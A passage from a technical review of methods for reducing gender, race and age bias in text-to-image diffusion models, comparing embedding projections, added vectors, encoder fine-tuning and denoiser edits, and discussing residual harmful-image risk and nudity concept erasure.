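The columns of P are the directions to keep, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pooled embeddings. The first term, Tr(PᵀΣP), is the total variance along the kept directions, so it rewards preserving the prompts' content. Each row of B represents one group's average, and the second term, weighted by λ, penalises directions along which these averages are large. The averages should be measured from the overall mean, as in fair PCA, because otherwise the penalty also removes what all the groups have in common. FairImagen's published formula omits this step.

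The software corrects a new prompt by multiplying its pooled embedding and every token row by PPᵀ, which keeps only the part of each that lies along the chosen directions. Stable Diffusion 3 uses the token rows for the prompt's details and the pooled embedding as a summary. Fu and colleagues tried keeping between 200 and 2,000 directions. Keeping fewer tended to improve fairness but made the images look worse and match their prompts less well.

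### Why FairImagen adds noise

After the projection, people can look oddly gender-neutral. In one example, the corrected model produced a clean-shaven firefighter with few distinctly male features, and Fu and colleagues warn that men can look feminine. This is plausible because an embedding halfway between "male" and "female" may describe a person with features of both. A gender test that relies on a classifier, as Na and colleagues' does, could still count such images as balanced.

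FairImagen therefore adds noise to the pooled embedding:

e″ = e′ + ε · δ · ν_g

e′ is the projected embedding, and ν_g is the difference between the average embedding of group g and the overall average. δ is a random strength drawn from those measured in the group's labelled prompts, and ε is a scale that the operator sets. With this noise, the same prompt produced a firefighter with a beard. The token rows get the projection but no noise.

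Because the noise follows ν_g, it is a random push along a demographic direction. Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of noise, using a score that is 0 if all images show one gender and 1 if the genders are equally frequent. Noise along the group directions scored 0.455, while noise in arbitrary directions scored 0.167. Both runs included the projection, so the projection alone seems to do little. Without the projection the score was 0.136, but it is unclear whether that run included the noise. If it did, neither step works alone, perhaps because the noise can determine the gender only after the projection has weakened the prompt's own gender association.

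In another experiment, they varied the strength of the push from −5 to 15 for images of firefighters. Negative values gave mostly men and large positive values mostly women. The switch came slightly above zero. They attribute this to the labelled prompts being mostly about men, which left the projected embedding still leaning male.

### Handling gender and race together

To correct gender and race together, FairImagen treats each combination as a separate group. Two genders and three races give six groups, such as Asian women and white men, and the software computes a single projection for all six.

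Fu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Sequential projection removes gender and then race. Stacking, which Kleindessner and colleagues had proposed, removes both in one step but treats them as separate lists of groups. Higher is better for all scores in the table.

| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.076 | 0.136 | 0.819 | 0.616 |
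| Sequential | 0.106 | 0.345 | 0.771 | 0.525 |
| Stacked | 0.227 | 0.345 | 0.799 | 0.569 |
| Joint groups | 0.429 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.601 |

Sequential projection has the worst prompt match and image quality, probably because each pass discards part of the embedding. It also barely improves the gender balance. Using joint groups balances gender much better than sequential projection does, but balances race slightly worse.

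Joint groups can also reveal differences that separate gender and race lists miss. For example, white men and Black women might score +1 along some direction, while white women and Black men score −1. If the groups are of equal size, the average is 0 for men, for women, for white people and for Black people, so stacking does not remove this direction even though it carries information about the combinations. Kleindessner and colleagues calculate that stacking two genders and three races removes at most three directions, while using six joint groups removes up to five.

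This doesn't fully explain the better gender score, because stacking already equalises the averages for men and women. The noise may matter more. With joint groups, each push is towards a combination such as "Black woman", so it always includes a gender. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### FairImagen's results on Stable Diffusion 3

In their main test, Fu and colleagues tuned the method on 20 professions and generated 12 images for each of 100 others. They used DeepFace, a face classifier, to label each face by gender and by one of five racial groups. For two groups, the fairness score is 1 minus the deviation ratio. For more groups, it adds up every group's distance from an equal share, whereas the deviation ratio uses only the largest distance. They measured prompt match with a rescaled CLIP score and image quality with MUSIQ, a model trained on people's ratings of images.

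The table also shows FairPrompt, which names a group in the prompt for each image and divides the images evenly among the groups. Fu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what a correction can achieve.

| Target | Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No correction | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Gender | FairImagen | 0.560 | – | 0.771 | 0.541 |
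| Gender | FairPrompt | 0.732 | – | 0.766 | 0.586 |
| Race | FairImagen | – | 0.389 | 0.760 | 0.536 |
| Race | FairPrompt | – | 0.444 | 0.752 | 0.566 |
| Both | FairImagen | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 |
| Both | FairPrompt | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.574 |

Before the correction, the more common gender made up about 92% of the images for a typical profession. FairImagen reduced this to 72%, and FairPrompt to 63%. FairImagen's score of 0.560 is better than it looks, because with only 12 images, even a method that gave each image an equal chance of showing a man or a woman would have an expected score of about 0.77. FairPrompt doesn't have this limit because it assigns the groups evenly instead of drawing them at random.

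The race scores may have their own ceiling. Fu and colleagues illustrate their method with three races, but the score covers five. A correction that produced three groups equally often and never the other two would score at most 0.5. If the experiments also used three races, this limit would help explain why even FairPrompt scored below 0.48.

FairImagen had the highest fairness scores of the embedding methods in the test, although its lead for gender is small. Counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps gendered words in the training data, scored 0.547 for gender, 0.013 below FairImagen. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of FairImagen's score across random seeds, which was 0.024.

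FairPrompt is the stronger competitor. It is fairer than FairImagen for both gender and race, and its images look better and match the prompt almost as well. Fu and colleagues object that someone has to write its prompts by hand, but Smith and colleagues describe systems that automatically append a random group when they detect a neutral profession, so the manual work is a weak reason to prefer FairImagen.

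The results for age give a better reason to edit the embedding. Naming an age group in the prompt, as FairPrompt does, raised the fairness score only from 0.165 to 0.210, while FairImagen reached 0.412. FairPrompt is therefore not a true upper bound, and editing the embedding may be more useful for attributes that the model tends to ignore when a prompt names them.

### Adding a group without removing anything

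*Embedding Arithmetic* skips the removal step. It uses 14 averaged vectors, one for each of two genders, four races and the eight gender-race combinations. For each image, the software picks one vector and adds it to the pooled CLIP embedding. FLUX.1-dev also receives token rows from T5, which the method leaves unchanged.

The main test used 100 images for each of four professions that were not used to compute the vectors. It measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if all images show one group and 1 if all groups are equally frequent. Entropy is a lenient measure, since a 63 to 37 split between two genders still scores 0.95. Each cell in the table gives the gender score first and the race score second. The second row is an adapted version of Chuang and colleagues' method.

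| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.21 |
| Chuang and colleagues, adapted | 0.88 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.24 |
| Gender vectors | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.22 | 0.95 / 0.23 |
| Joint vectors | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.80 |

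Adding a vector gave a better gender balance than Chuang and colleagues' correction for all four professions. The gap was widest for nurses, where their correction had no effect on gender. The joint vectors also improved racial balance. The gender vectors did little to improve racial balance and made firefighters less racially diverse.

The images also remained recognisable. Three question-answering models checked whether each picture showed the intended occupation, such as mechanic. With the joint vectors, their average confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for mechanics and stayed at 0.57 for nurses.

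The weakness is that the vector had the same strength, 1.25, for every profession. In a separate experiment, carpenters changed from male to female at a strength of about 0.75, but nurses changed from female to male only at about 1.5. This probably explains why the joint vectors scored 0.68 for nurses, a split of about 82 to 18. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, flight attendants scored only 0.53, or about 88 to 12. An operator can't just raise the strength for every profession, because above 3 the profession began to disappear from the picture.

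The classifier again limited which groups the correction covers. *Embedding Arithmetic* used one trained on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces. It often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so the method leaves both groups out. On the same portraits, DeepFace, the classifier used to evaluate FairImagen, identified race correctly 88% of the time and gender 96%.

### One fixed shift for every image

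Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, add the same shift to every image instead of drawing a group. They look for a point in embedding space from which the starting noise alone produces each group equally often. To find it, they take captions that contain "person", substitute or add words such as "woman" or "old", and average the embeddings for each label. They then try many combinations of shifts between these averages. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the search over 100 seeds ended with

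X′ = X + 0.3 (c_old − c_young) − 0.15 (c_black − c_white)

where X is the prompt's embedding and each c is the average for one label. The share of young people fell from 90% to 47%. Gender had been even at the start and ended at 45% men and 55% women.

The intermediate steps show that the attributes are closely linked. The shift towards "old" reduced the share of white people from 23% to 15%, and the race term brought it back to 24%, so the race term only reversed a side effect of the age correction.

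The search can also go wrong when the sample is small. With 20 seeds, the uncorrected model produced 25% men, so Vice and colleagues corrected for a gender imbalance, but that imbalance was absent in the run with 100 seeds.

The shift was tuned on a neutral prompt such as "a picture of a person", so it is unlikely to balance professions. Prompts for mechanics need a push towards "female" and those for nurses a push towards "male", so no single gender shift can suit both. Sampling a group for each image avoids this problem if the vectors are strong enough.

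### Which mix to aim for

Nearly all these tests give the best scores to equal shares. Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely justify this target. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) illustrate the alternatives with ten pictures of CEOs. Equal shares would mean five women. Matching the real world would mean one, since women lead about 10% of Fortune 500 companies. Deliberately over-representing women could mean ten.

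One argument for equal shares is that pictures influence beliefs. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's estimates of how common a group is in the real world. A model that reproduces today's workforce could therefore reinforce the idea that some jobs are for men. Equal shares also work for prompts such as "a smart person", for which no statistics exist.

Using real-world shares also raises practical questions, such as which country and year to choose. Individual users may hardly notice these shares. If 10% of generated CEOs are women, someone who asks for four pictures will see only men about 66% of the time.

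But the influence of pictures is also a reason to show the world accurately. Someone who sees pictures of as many female as male firefighters may overestimate how many women do the job. For race, an equal share depends on how many groups are listed. Each group gets a third of the images if there are three and a fifth if there are five, regardless of its share of the population. Smith and colleagues add that a model can reach an even split and still serve one group worse, for example with less accurate images.

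Users may not want equal shares either. Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the United States to estimate the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. In all six categories, the average answer differed clearly from an even split and leaned towards participants' estimates of the real share. In three categories, it did not differ significantly from the average estimate.

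The participants gave their estimates first, which may have influenced their later answers, although nine unrelated questions helped hide the purpose. They also judged groups of ten, while a user who asks for one picture sees no proportions. As Richter and colleagues point out, users' preferences do not determine what is ethically right.

Matching the real world would still require a correction. Smith and colleagues cite an audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce statistics.

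Some prompts already imply the gender and racial makeup of the people to be shown. In February 2024, Google suspended the generation of images of people in Gemini after it had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Richter and colleagues report that these included indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms. They attribute the pictures to a policy of over-representing women and minorities. A prompt about German soldiers in that war refers to a particular population that neither equal shares nor today's statistics describe.

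Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen and FairPrompt on prompts of this kind, including "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". FairPrompt added some women, while FairImagen still showed mostly men. Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen adapts to what the prompt implies.

A less favourable explanation is that the correction was too weak to overcome a strong association. FairImagen has no information about history and treats "the Pope" the same way as "a nurse". The strength of an association doesn't show whether it reflects a fact or a stereotype. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, nurses needed a push twice as strong as carpenters did, although men can be nurses. A setting strong enough to balance nurses might also produce female popes.

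It would be safer to decide whether a prompt leaves gender open before correcting it. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports balanced genders for neutral prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and fewer wrong images than earlier methods when the prompt names a gender. Prompts that only imply a gender are harder. The wording of "a middle ages blacksmith" doesn't mark the person as male, so a system would need some knowledge of history to leave that prompt alone, perhaps from a language model that reads the prompt first.

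## Bias that remains in the denoiser after the embedding is corrected

Chuang and colleagues' projection removed most of the gender information from prompts but did little to balance the genders in the images, because the denoiser is itself biased. The procedure that runs the denoiser can add to this bias. Any method that edits only the prompt embedding can therefore correct the embedding and still leave the images skewed.

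### When two prompts nearly coincide

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) proved in *Bias Begets Bias* that if the embedding of "nurse" lies close enough to that of "woman nurse", the model must produce almost the same images for both prompts.

They compare the images from two prompts by total variation distance. It is 0 if every image is equally likely under either prompt, and 1 if the two prompts have no images in common. The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the denoiser responds smoothly to the embedding, so that moving the embedding by a distance d changes the denoiser's output by at most L × d, for some constant L. Second, the groups look different: the total variation distance between "woman nurse" images and "man nurse" images is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. Now suppose that the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" are at most this far apart:

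d ≤ ε / (L√T)

where T is the length of the denoising process. Then the images for "nurse" are within ε of those for "woman nurse", and at least 1 − 2ε away from those for "man nurse".

The proof follows the denoiser through the whole process. By the first assumption, its outputs for "nurse" and "woman nurse" never differ by more than L × d. A standard result on random processes, Girsanov's theorem, turns this into a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is at most the squared difference added up over the process, T × L² × d². Pinsker's inequality then converts divergence into total variation:

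TV("nurse", "woman nurse") ≤ √(½ · T · L² · d²) ≤ L · d · √T ≤ ε

By the second assumption, "man nurse" is at least 1 − ε away from "woman nurse". Since "nurse" is within ε of "woman nurse", it must be at least 1 − 2ε away from "man nurse". With ε = 0.1, the images for "nurse" overlap by at least 90% with those for "woman nurse" and by at most 20% with those for "man nurse".

Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the required closeness is extreme. Classifier-free guidance makes the requirement even stricter, because a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies L by 7.5 and so divides the permitted distance by 7.5.

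They conclude that an unbiased embedding is a necessary condition for balanced images. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that a neutral prompt's embedding must not be almost identical to that of one group's prompt. It implies nothing about an embedding of "nurse" that is moderately closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse", and most real embeddings are probably like that.

### Balanced pictures, biased words

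Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch to see how a moderate gender bias in the text embedding affects it. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. They represented the prompts with word embeddings that have a known gender bias. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 to "woman" and 0.26 to "man", while "philosopher" has a similarity of 0.18 to "woman" and 0.29 to "man". "Person" is about equally similar to both.

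The trained model generated 170 pictures for each word. Two reviewers discarded the unusable ones and sorted the rest by gender. Women made up 59.6% of 109 nurses, 50.4% of 139 people and 44.6% of 130 philosophers. These differences match the gender associations in the word embeddings, even though the training data contained as many male nurses as female ones. This is probably because the model had also learned to generate women for the word "woman", and some of this carried over to "nurse", which has a similar embedding.

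The samples are too small to show much more than the direction of the bias. A balanced model would produce a split as uneven as the one for nurses about 6% of the time, and as uneven as the one for philosophers about 25% of the time. The pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels, and the reviewers had to discard many. Still, a 60 to 40 split is far from the near-identity in the theorem. The denoiser seems to have learned from the balanced training pictures to compensate for most of the bias in the words.

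A denoiser trained on skewed pictures can produce skewed images even from a neutral embedding. Suppose that "man nurse" sits at −1 on a line, "woman nurse" at 1 and the corrected "nurse" at 0. If the denoiser draws women for every point above −0.3, it will draw only women for "nurse", even though its embedding is equally far from "man nurse" and "woman nurse".

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the embedding seems to explain only part of the gender skew. Across 146 professions, Kuchlous and colleagues found a mild correlation between an embedding's lean towards "man" and the share of men in the images.

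### Measuring the bias before and after the denoiser

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightFair*, found a clearer relationship by comparing text with pictures, both encoded by CLIP. For example, they measured the distance from the text "CEO" to the average encoding of male CEO pictures and to that of female CEO pictures. Across 80 occupations, with 500 images generated for each, the larger the difference between the two distances, the stronger the gender bias in the images tended to be.

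Han and colleagues also compared the bias before and after the denoiser for six occupations. They first measured how much closer the neutral prompt is to one gendered version of the prompt than to the other, then made the same comparison with pictures generated from the three prompts. The difference was larger for the pictures, and they conclude that the denoiser amplifies the text encoder's bias. This is plausible, but CLIP's distances between texts and between pictures may not be on the same scale, so the size of the amplification is uncertain.

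One remedy is to fine-tune the text encoder. The main term of the loss makes a neutral prompt equally distant from the average picture of each group. A second term evens out how well each group's pictures match their prompts, and a third keeps the neutral prompt close to the average of all the groups. The original encoder is used for the first quarter of denoising and the fine-tuned one after that. Switching earlier added irrelevant objects to the pictures, while switching much later left the bias about as strong as it was without correction.

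This correction lowered gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 on v2.1, on an imbalance score where 0 means equal shares. Racial bias fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on v1.5 and from 0.63 to 0.40 on v2.1. The correction was weaker outside the standard template. With 30 prompts about occupations from a collection of real captions, the gender score on v1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. For pictures of three people on v2.1, it fell from 0.70 to 0.62.

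Han and colleagues prove that equal distances and equal shares are equivalent, but only under certain assumptions about the model. A remaining score of 0.30 means either that training didn't fully equalise the distances or that the denoiser doesn't meet the assumptions. They argue that the denoiser's bias depends on the text, because the denoiser shows little bias when the prompt names a gender. But that result only shows that the denoiser can draw both men and women, not how it would divide its images if the text were perfectly neutral.

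### The sampler also matters

The same denoiser, given the same prompt, can be more or less biased depending on how the software runs it. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) varied the sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps. With Stable Diffusion v2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", it tested between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. The bias kept increasing even though image quality stopped improving early on.

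The effect can be much larger in small models. In a model trained on handwritten digits whose background colour usually depends on the digit, changing only the number of steps raised the share of images with the usual colour from 46% to 74%. Roos and colleagues suggest that taking fewer, larger steps introduces numerical errors that push some images away from the most typical result.

They also tested whether stronger classifier-free guidance increases bias, as its effect on variety would suggest. It did, for digits and for a model trained on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The models could be less biased than their training data at low guidance but became more biased than the data at high guidance. The experiments did not vary the guidance scale on Stable Diffusion.

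A developer could use these settings to reduce bias a little without any downside, but Roos and colleagues found that the settings can't remove it. With 94.9% men, the generated lawyers would still have a deviation ratio of 0.90. In practice, the settings matter more for comparing papers, since two teams that test the same model with different step counts may start from different levels of bias.

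Roos and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared Stable Diffusion's images with its training data and found that much of the apparent bias amplification came from a mismatch between the prompts and the training captions. The captions are detailed and often mention gender, whereas the test prompts are short and neutral.

The experiments broadly suggest that a correction has to act before the attribute it targets is settled. In the digit model, extra random noise affected the bias only in a middle stretch of the process, because the colour was still undecided at the very start and settled by the end. Han and colleagues' switch after the first quarter fits this pattern, as does Kim and colleagues' finding that earlier updates to the embedding change the person more coherently than later ones.

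### Correcting both parts together

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue that developers should correct the text encoder and the denoiser together. The denoiser learned to generate images from the original, biased embeddings, so a corrected embedding may lie in a region that its training never covered. When the prompt asks for a nurse, the denoiser may then draw something that is neither a male nor a female nurse. If developers correct only the denoiser, the text encoder still produces an embedding biased towards one group.

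CO-ALIGN represents each part of the model with a concept graph, a table of similarities between concepts such as "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse". For the text encoder, it computes the similarity between two prompts by averaging each prompt's token embeddings and taking the cosine between the two averages.

The denoiser has no single embedding for a concept, so Mansi and colleagues build a fingerprint for each concept. They generate an image of the concept, compute its CLIP score, and then calculate how strongly the score depends on the weights of each attention head in the cross-attention layers. The fingerprint keeps only the heads whose influence is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Two concepts are similar if they rely on the same heads to the same extent.

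Training makes "nurse" equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse", and holds those two in place. The loss works with ranks. In simplified form, the rank of group j is

r_j = (1/n) · ( 1 + Σ_k σ( (A_k − A_j) / 0.05 ) )

where n is the number of concepts, A_j is the similarity between "nurse" and group j, and σ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "female nurse" and 0.8 to "male nurse", the comparison between them adds σ(2) = 0.88 to the male rank and σ(−2) = 0.12 to the female one. The target is a tie, which requires equal similarities.

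The software first trains a small addition to the text encoder, which takes about five minutes on one A100 graphics card. It then freezes the encoder and trains the denoiser's cross-attention weights to fit the new embeddings, which takes about three hours. After training, generation is as fast as before.

### How well the joint correction works

Mansi and colleagues tested CO-ALIGN on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 500 images for each of four occupations: nurse, doctor, firefighter and receptionist. FairFace labelled the faces. Their measure, fairness discrepancy, is

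FD = √( Σ (p_i − 1/K)² )

where p_i is the share of group i and K is the number of groups. The table shows averages over the four occupations, for two genders, three age groups and four races. "Fine-tuning" trains the text encoder using feedback from generated images. DiffLens finds features inside the denoiser that carry demographic information and suppresses those responsible for the bias.

| Method | Part it changes | Gender | Age | Race |
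|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning | Text encoder | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.207 |
| IntDiff | Denoiser | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| DiffLens | Denoiser | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

For gender, a score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.032 to about 52 to 48. The next-best method, DiffLens, scores 0.046, or about 53 to 47, so the 30% improvement over it means little. Even a fair coin toss for each of 500 images would score about 0.025 on average. The advantage for race is much more substantial. On age, DiffLens and IntDiff score better than CO-ALIGN, but by too little to matter.

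In the gender column, fine-tuning the text encoder alone reached 0.050, and DiffLens reached 0.046 without changing the text encoder. These results don't support the view that both the text encoder and the denoiser need correcting to get a balanced mix. Fine-tuning did not improve the age balance, but its image-quality scores are identical for all three attributes, so Mansi and colleagues probably tested a single model that was not trained to balance age.

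Their stronger argument concerns incoherent images. They showed each picture to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether it depicted the requested occupation, a male or female version of it, or none of these. Fine-tuning, UCE, IntDiff and Chuang and colleagues' projection all produced many more pictures that depicted none of these than the unmodified model did. According to the paper, CO-ALIGN's rate of such pictures was 88% below the unmodified model's, though the paper elsewhere describes the two as comparable. The comparison left out DiffLens, the best of the methods that change only the denoiser.

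A direct test of the explanation would count incoherent images after CO-ALIGN's first stage and again after its second. Mansi and colleagues give only example pictures, in which the new text encoder produces incoherent images until the denoiser is trained to match it. The examples fit their explanation, but the other methods could have failed for other reasons, such as corrections that were too strong.

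All this evidence comes from one 2022 model and four occupations, with no test on occupations left out of the training. Newer transformer-based denoisers would need a different way of computing the fingerprints. CO-ALIGN also has to change the denoiser's weights, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of working with the embedding.

### Moving a forbidden concept's neighbours

Mansi and colleagues also used CO-ALIGN to help with concept erasure. Methods that erase "nudity" tend to erase closely related terms too, but more distant, indirect terms may still produce nude images. CO-ALIGN therefore moves these terms closer to "nudity" in both the text encoder and the denoiser before the erasure method runs.

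They moved two sexual terms in this way and tested five terms, including "shirtless" and "attractive female". The table shows the average percentage of images that LLaVA flagged as containing nudity.

| Erasure method | Alone | After CO-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 60.4 |
| UCE | 29.6 | 10.0 |
| ESD | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| SAFREE | 18.8 | 1.2 |

SAFREE's improvement came from only one of the five terms, because SAFREE on its own already blocked the other four completely. It failed on the fifth, where LLaVA flagged 94% of the images. That term was one of the two that CO-ALIGN had moved. An operator who knew about it could instead have tried adding it to SAFREE's list of phrases, which requires no training.

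The results with UCE and ESD are better evidence that the effect spreads. For the three terms that Mansi and colleagues had not moved directly, the average flagged rate fell from 6.7% to zero with UCE and from 8.0% to 0.7% with ESD. These terms had moved closer to "nudity" along with their neighbours.

The first row shows that using CO-ALIGN without an erasure method makes the model produce more nudity, because its only effect is to strengthen the association. Mansi and colleagues say they won't release models from this intermediate stage. The same spreading effect could also cause problems in a fairness correction, where changing "nurse" might unintentionally shift related occupations.

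### The house behind the man

A correction can balance the people in the images and still introduce a stereotype in the background. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When UCE and IntDiff changed the man's race, the house changed too, and for some groups it became poorer or more run-down, even though the prompt still described a successful man.

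The text embedding and the denoiser have both learned which things tend to appear together. Pushing an image towards a racial group can therefore add whatever the training pictures associate with that group, and a push that acts on the whole image can't be limited to the person. The deviation ratio can't reveal this problem because it is based only on counts of people.

Park and colleagues' method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), leaves the prompt's embedding as it is and supplies the chosen group inside some of the denoiser's cross-attention layers:

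softmax( [QKᵀ/√d, S] ) · [V, V_a]

The first part of each bracket is ordinary cross-attention with the user's prompt. V_a holds the value vectors for a phrase such as "a female person". S holds scores that a small added network computes from the image features, and each score sets how much a location draws on that phrase. The scores should be high on a face or body and close to zero on a wall.

To train the network, Park and colleagues generated 2,000 pictures for each group and used another model to outline the people. In half of the training task, the prompt names the group in the picture, and the network learns to add nothing. In the other half, the prompt names a different group, and the network has to restore the original person, with a penalty for any attention outside the outline. The model doesn't need outlines to generate new images. The software picks a group for each image, as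 in the random draw of direction vectors.

On v1.5, with 160 images for each of the 36 WinoBias occupations, the deviation ratio fell from 0.71 to 0.06 for gender and from 0.60 to 0.04 for race. An unbiased random draw between two genders would average about 0.06 with this many images, so hardly any gender imbalance is left to remove. In the same test, IntDiff reached 0.26 for gender and 0.16 for race.

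EFA's gender correction also changed the backgrounds far less than IntDiff's. The LPIPS distance from the original image, measured outside the person, was 0.04 for EFA and 0.23 for IntDiff. A modified version of Concept Algebra balanced gender even better than EFA, at 0.02, but its LPIPS distance was 0.16. Gender balance is therefore a poor guide to how much the rest of the picture changed.

LPIPS measures how much a background changed, not whether it looks poorer. The only evidence for the link between race and run-down houses is example pictures. Finding out how common the link is would require rating the houses, offices or clothes in a large sample of images and comparing the ratings across groups.

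EFA adds 0.29 seconds to the 3.69 seconds normally needed to generate an image. It works poorly in crowded scenes where the original model draws faces unclearly, because the added network can't detect which areas to change. It also keeps any stereotypes in the original background.

### What an unchanged denoiser can still do

However, methods that leave the denoiser unchanged have produced good results. Li and colleagues' added vectors and FairImagen both made images much more balanced. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, Kim and colleagues achieved better balance by adjusting the embedding during denoising than Han and colleagues did by retraining the text encoder. The difference was largest for race, where Kim and colleagues' imbalance score was 0.15 and Han and colleagues' was 0.40.

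These methods pick a group for each image, so the denoiser doesn't have to divide images from an ambiguous prompt evenly between groups. The theory about neutral embeddings doesn't account for this advantage. The denoiser only has to draw a female nurse, for example, when the embedding describes one, which it learned to do in training. Its own bias can still override a weak change to the embedding, but a stronger change or repeated feedback can make up for much of that.

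Methods that look for a single neutral embedding depend much more on the denoiser. Projection and Han and colleagues' equal-distance method both place the embedding in the middle, so the denoiser's own bias still affects the images. Fine-tuning the text encoder with feedback from generated images can do better, because it can move the embedding far enough from the middle to offset that bias. This probably explains how it reached 0.050 for gender with the denoiser unchanged.

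Working inside the denoiser is therefore easiest to justify when balance isn't the only aim. EFA can change a person without changing the house because it acts at particular locations, while a change to the prompt's embedding can affect every location. CO-ALIGN generates images at normal speed, whereas Kim and colleagues' repeated updates make each image take more than ten times as long.

It is less clear whether embedding corrections also produce more incoherent images. In Kim and colleagues' gender test, the CLIP score rose slightly, from 29.90 to 30.08, but their method explicitly raises the image's CLIP similarity to the prompt, so the score isn't an independent check. Mansi and colleagues' comparison did not include Kim and colleagues' method, FairImagen or the added vectors. Running the LLaVA test from that comparison on these methods would show whether an embedding that clearly describes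 one group causes the same failures as one that lies between two groups.

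## Harmful content that control of the prompt embedding cannot prevent

The denoiser can produce a skewed mix of people from a neutral embedding, and for similar reasons it can occasionally produce a harmful image from a safe embedding. Other harms come from an uploaded photograph or depend on facts the model never receives, such as whether the person in the picture agreed to be depicted.

### Why the risk rarely reaches zero

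An embedding doesn't determine a single image, because the starting noise is random. It selects a distribution of images, some of which may be harmful. Let r(e) be the probability that embedding e produces a harmful one. A correction f replaces each prompt's embedding c with f(c), so the harmful share of all images is

R = Σ w(c) · r(f(c)) ≥ r_min

where w(c) is the share of requests with embedding c, and r_min is the lowest risk among the embeddings that the correction can choose from. The inequality holds because R is an average, which can't be lower than its smallest term. Unless some embedding gives harmful images zero probability, moving every prompt to the safest one still leaves a risk of r_min.

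Even a very small r_min matters for a large service. If r_min is 1 in 1,000, a million images would include about 1,000 harmful ones. Tests of the usual size can't rule out such a rate, since a method that produces no harmful images in 1,000 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

A useful correction can only choose embeddings that still give users roughly what they asked for. This rules out an embedding that always produces a grey square, even though it would have zero risk. The lowest achievable risk is therefore probably close to zero for a prompt about a kitchen and higher for one about people on a beach.

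This bound applies to corrections that set the embedding independently of the starting noise. STG adjusts the embedding as the image forms, so in principle it could produce a harmless image from every starting noise. However, it is limited by its detector, and on FLUX 30% of its images were still harmful at the strongest setting.

Editing the prompt embedding c changes only one of the two predictions that guidance combines at each step. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the step uses 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. For the same noisy image, the prediction without the prompt stays the same, and it still reflects everything the denoiser learned from its training images. The formula subtracts this prediction, so it isn't a direct source of harmful content, but an operator who wants to change it needs another tool, such as a negative prompt.

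Because of its training, the denoiser can also produce harmful images from harmless prompts. Li and colleagues give the example of "a beautiful woman", which can lead Stable Diffusion to produce a nude. A vector added to every prompt can make this less likely, but a method that corrects only prompts it recognises as unsafe would leave this one unchanged.

Changing the denoiser can reduce the remaining risk, as DTVI's second stage did. Developers can also filter the training data, but Li and colleagues note that retraining on filtered data is expensive and often makes the model worse.

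Checking the finished image takes fewer resources, but it blocks some harmless pictures. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 corrected images are still harmful, and that a detector misses 20% of the harmful images and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would let 20 harmful images through and block 495 harmless ones. That may be a good trade-off for a children's app, but an illustrator would probably find it annoying.

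### Offensive words inside the picture

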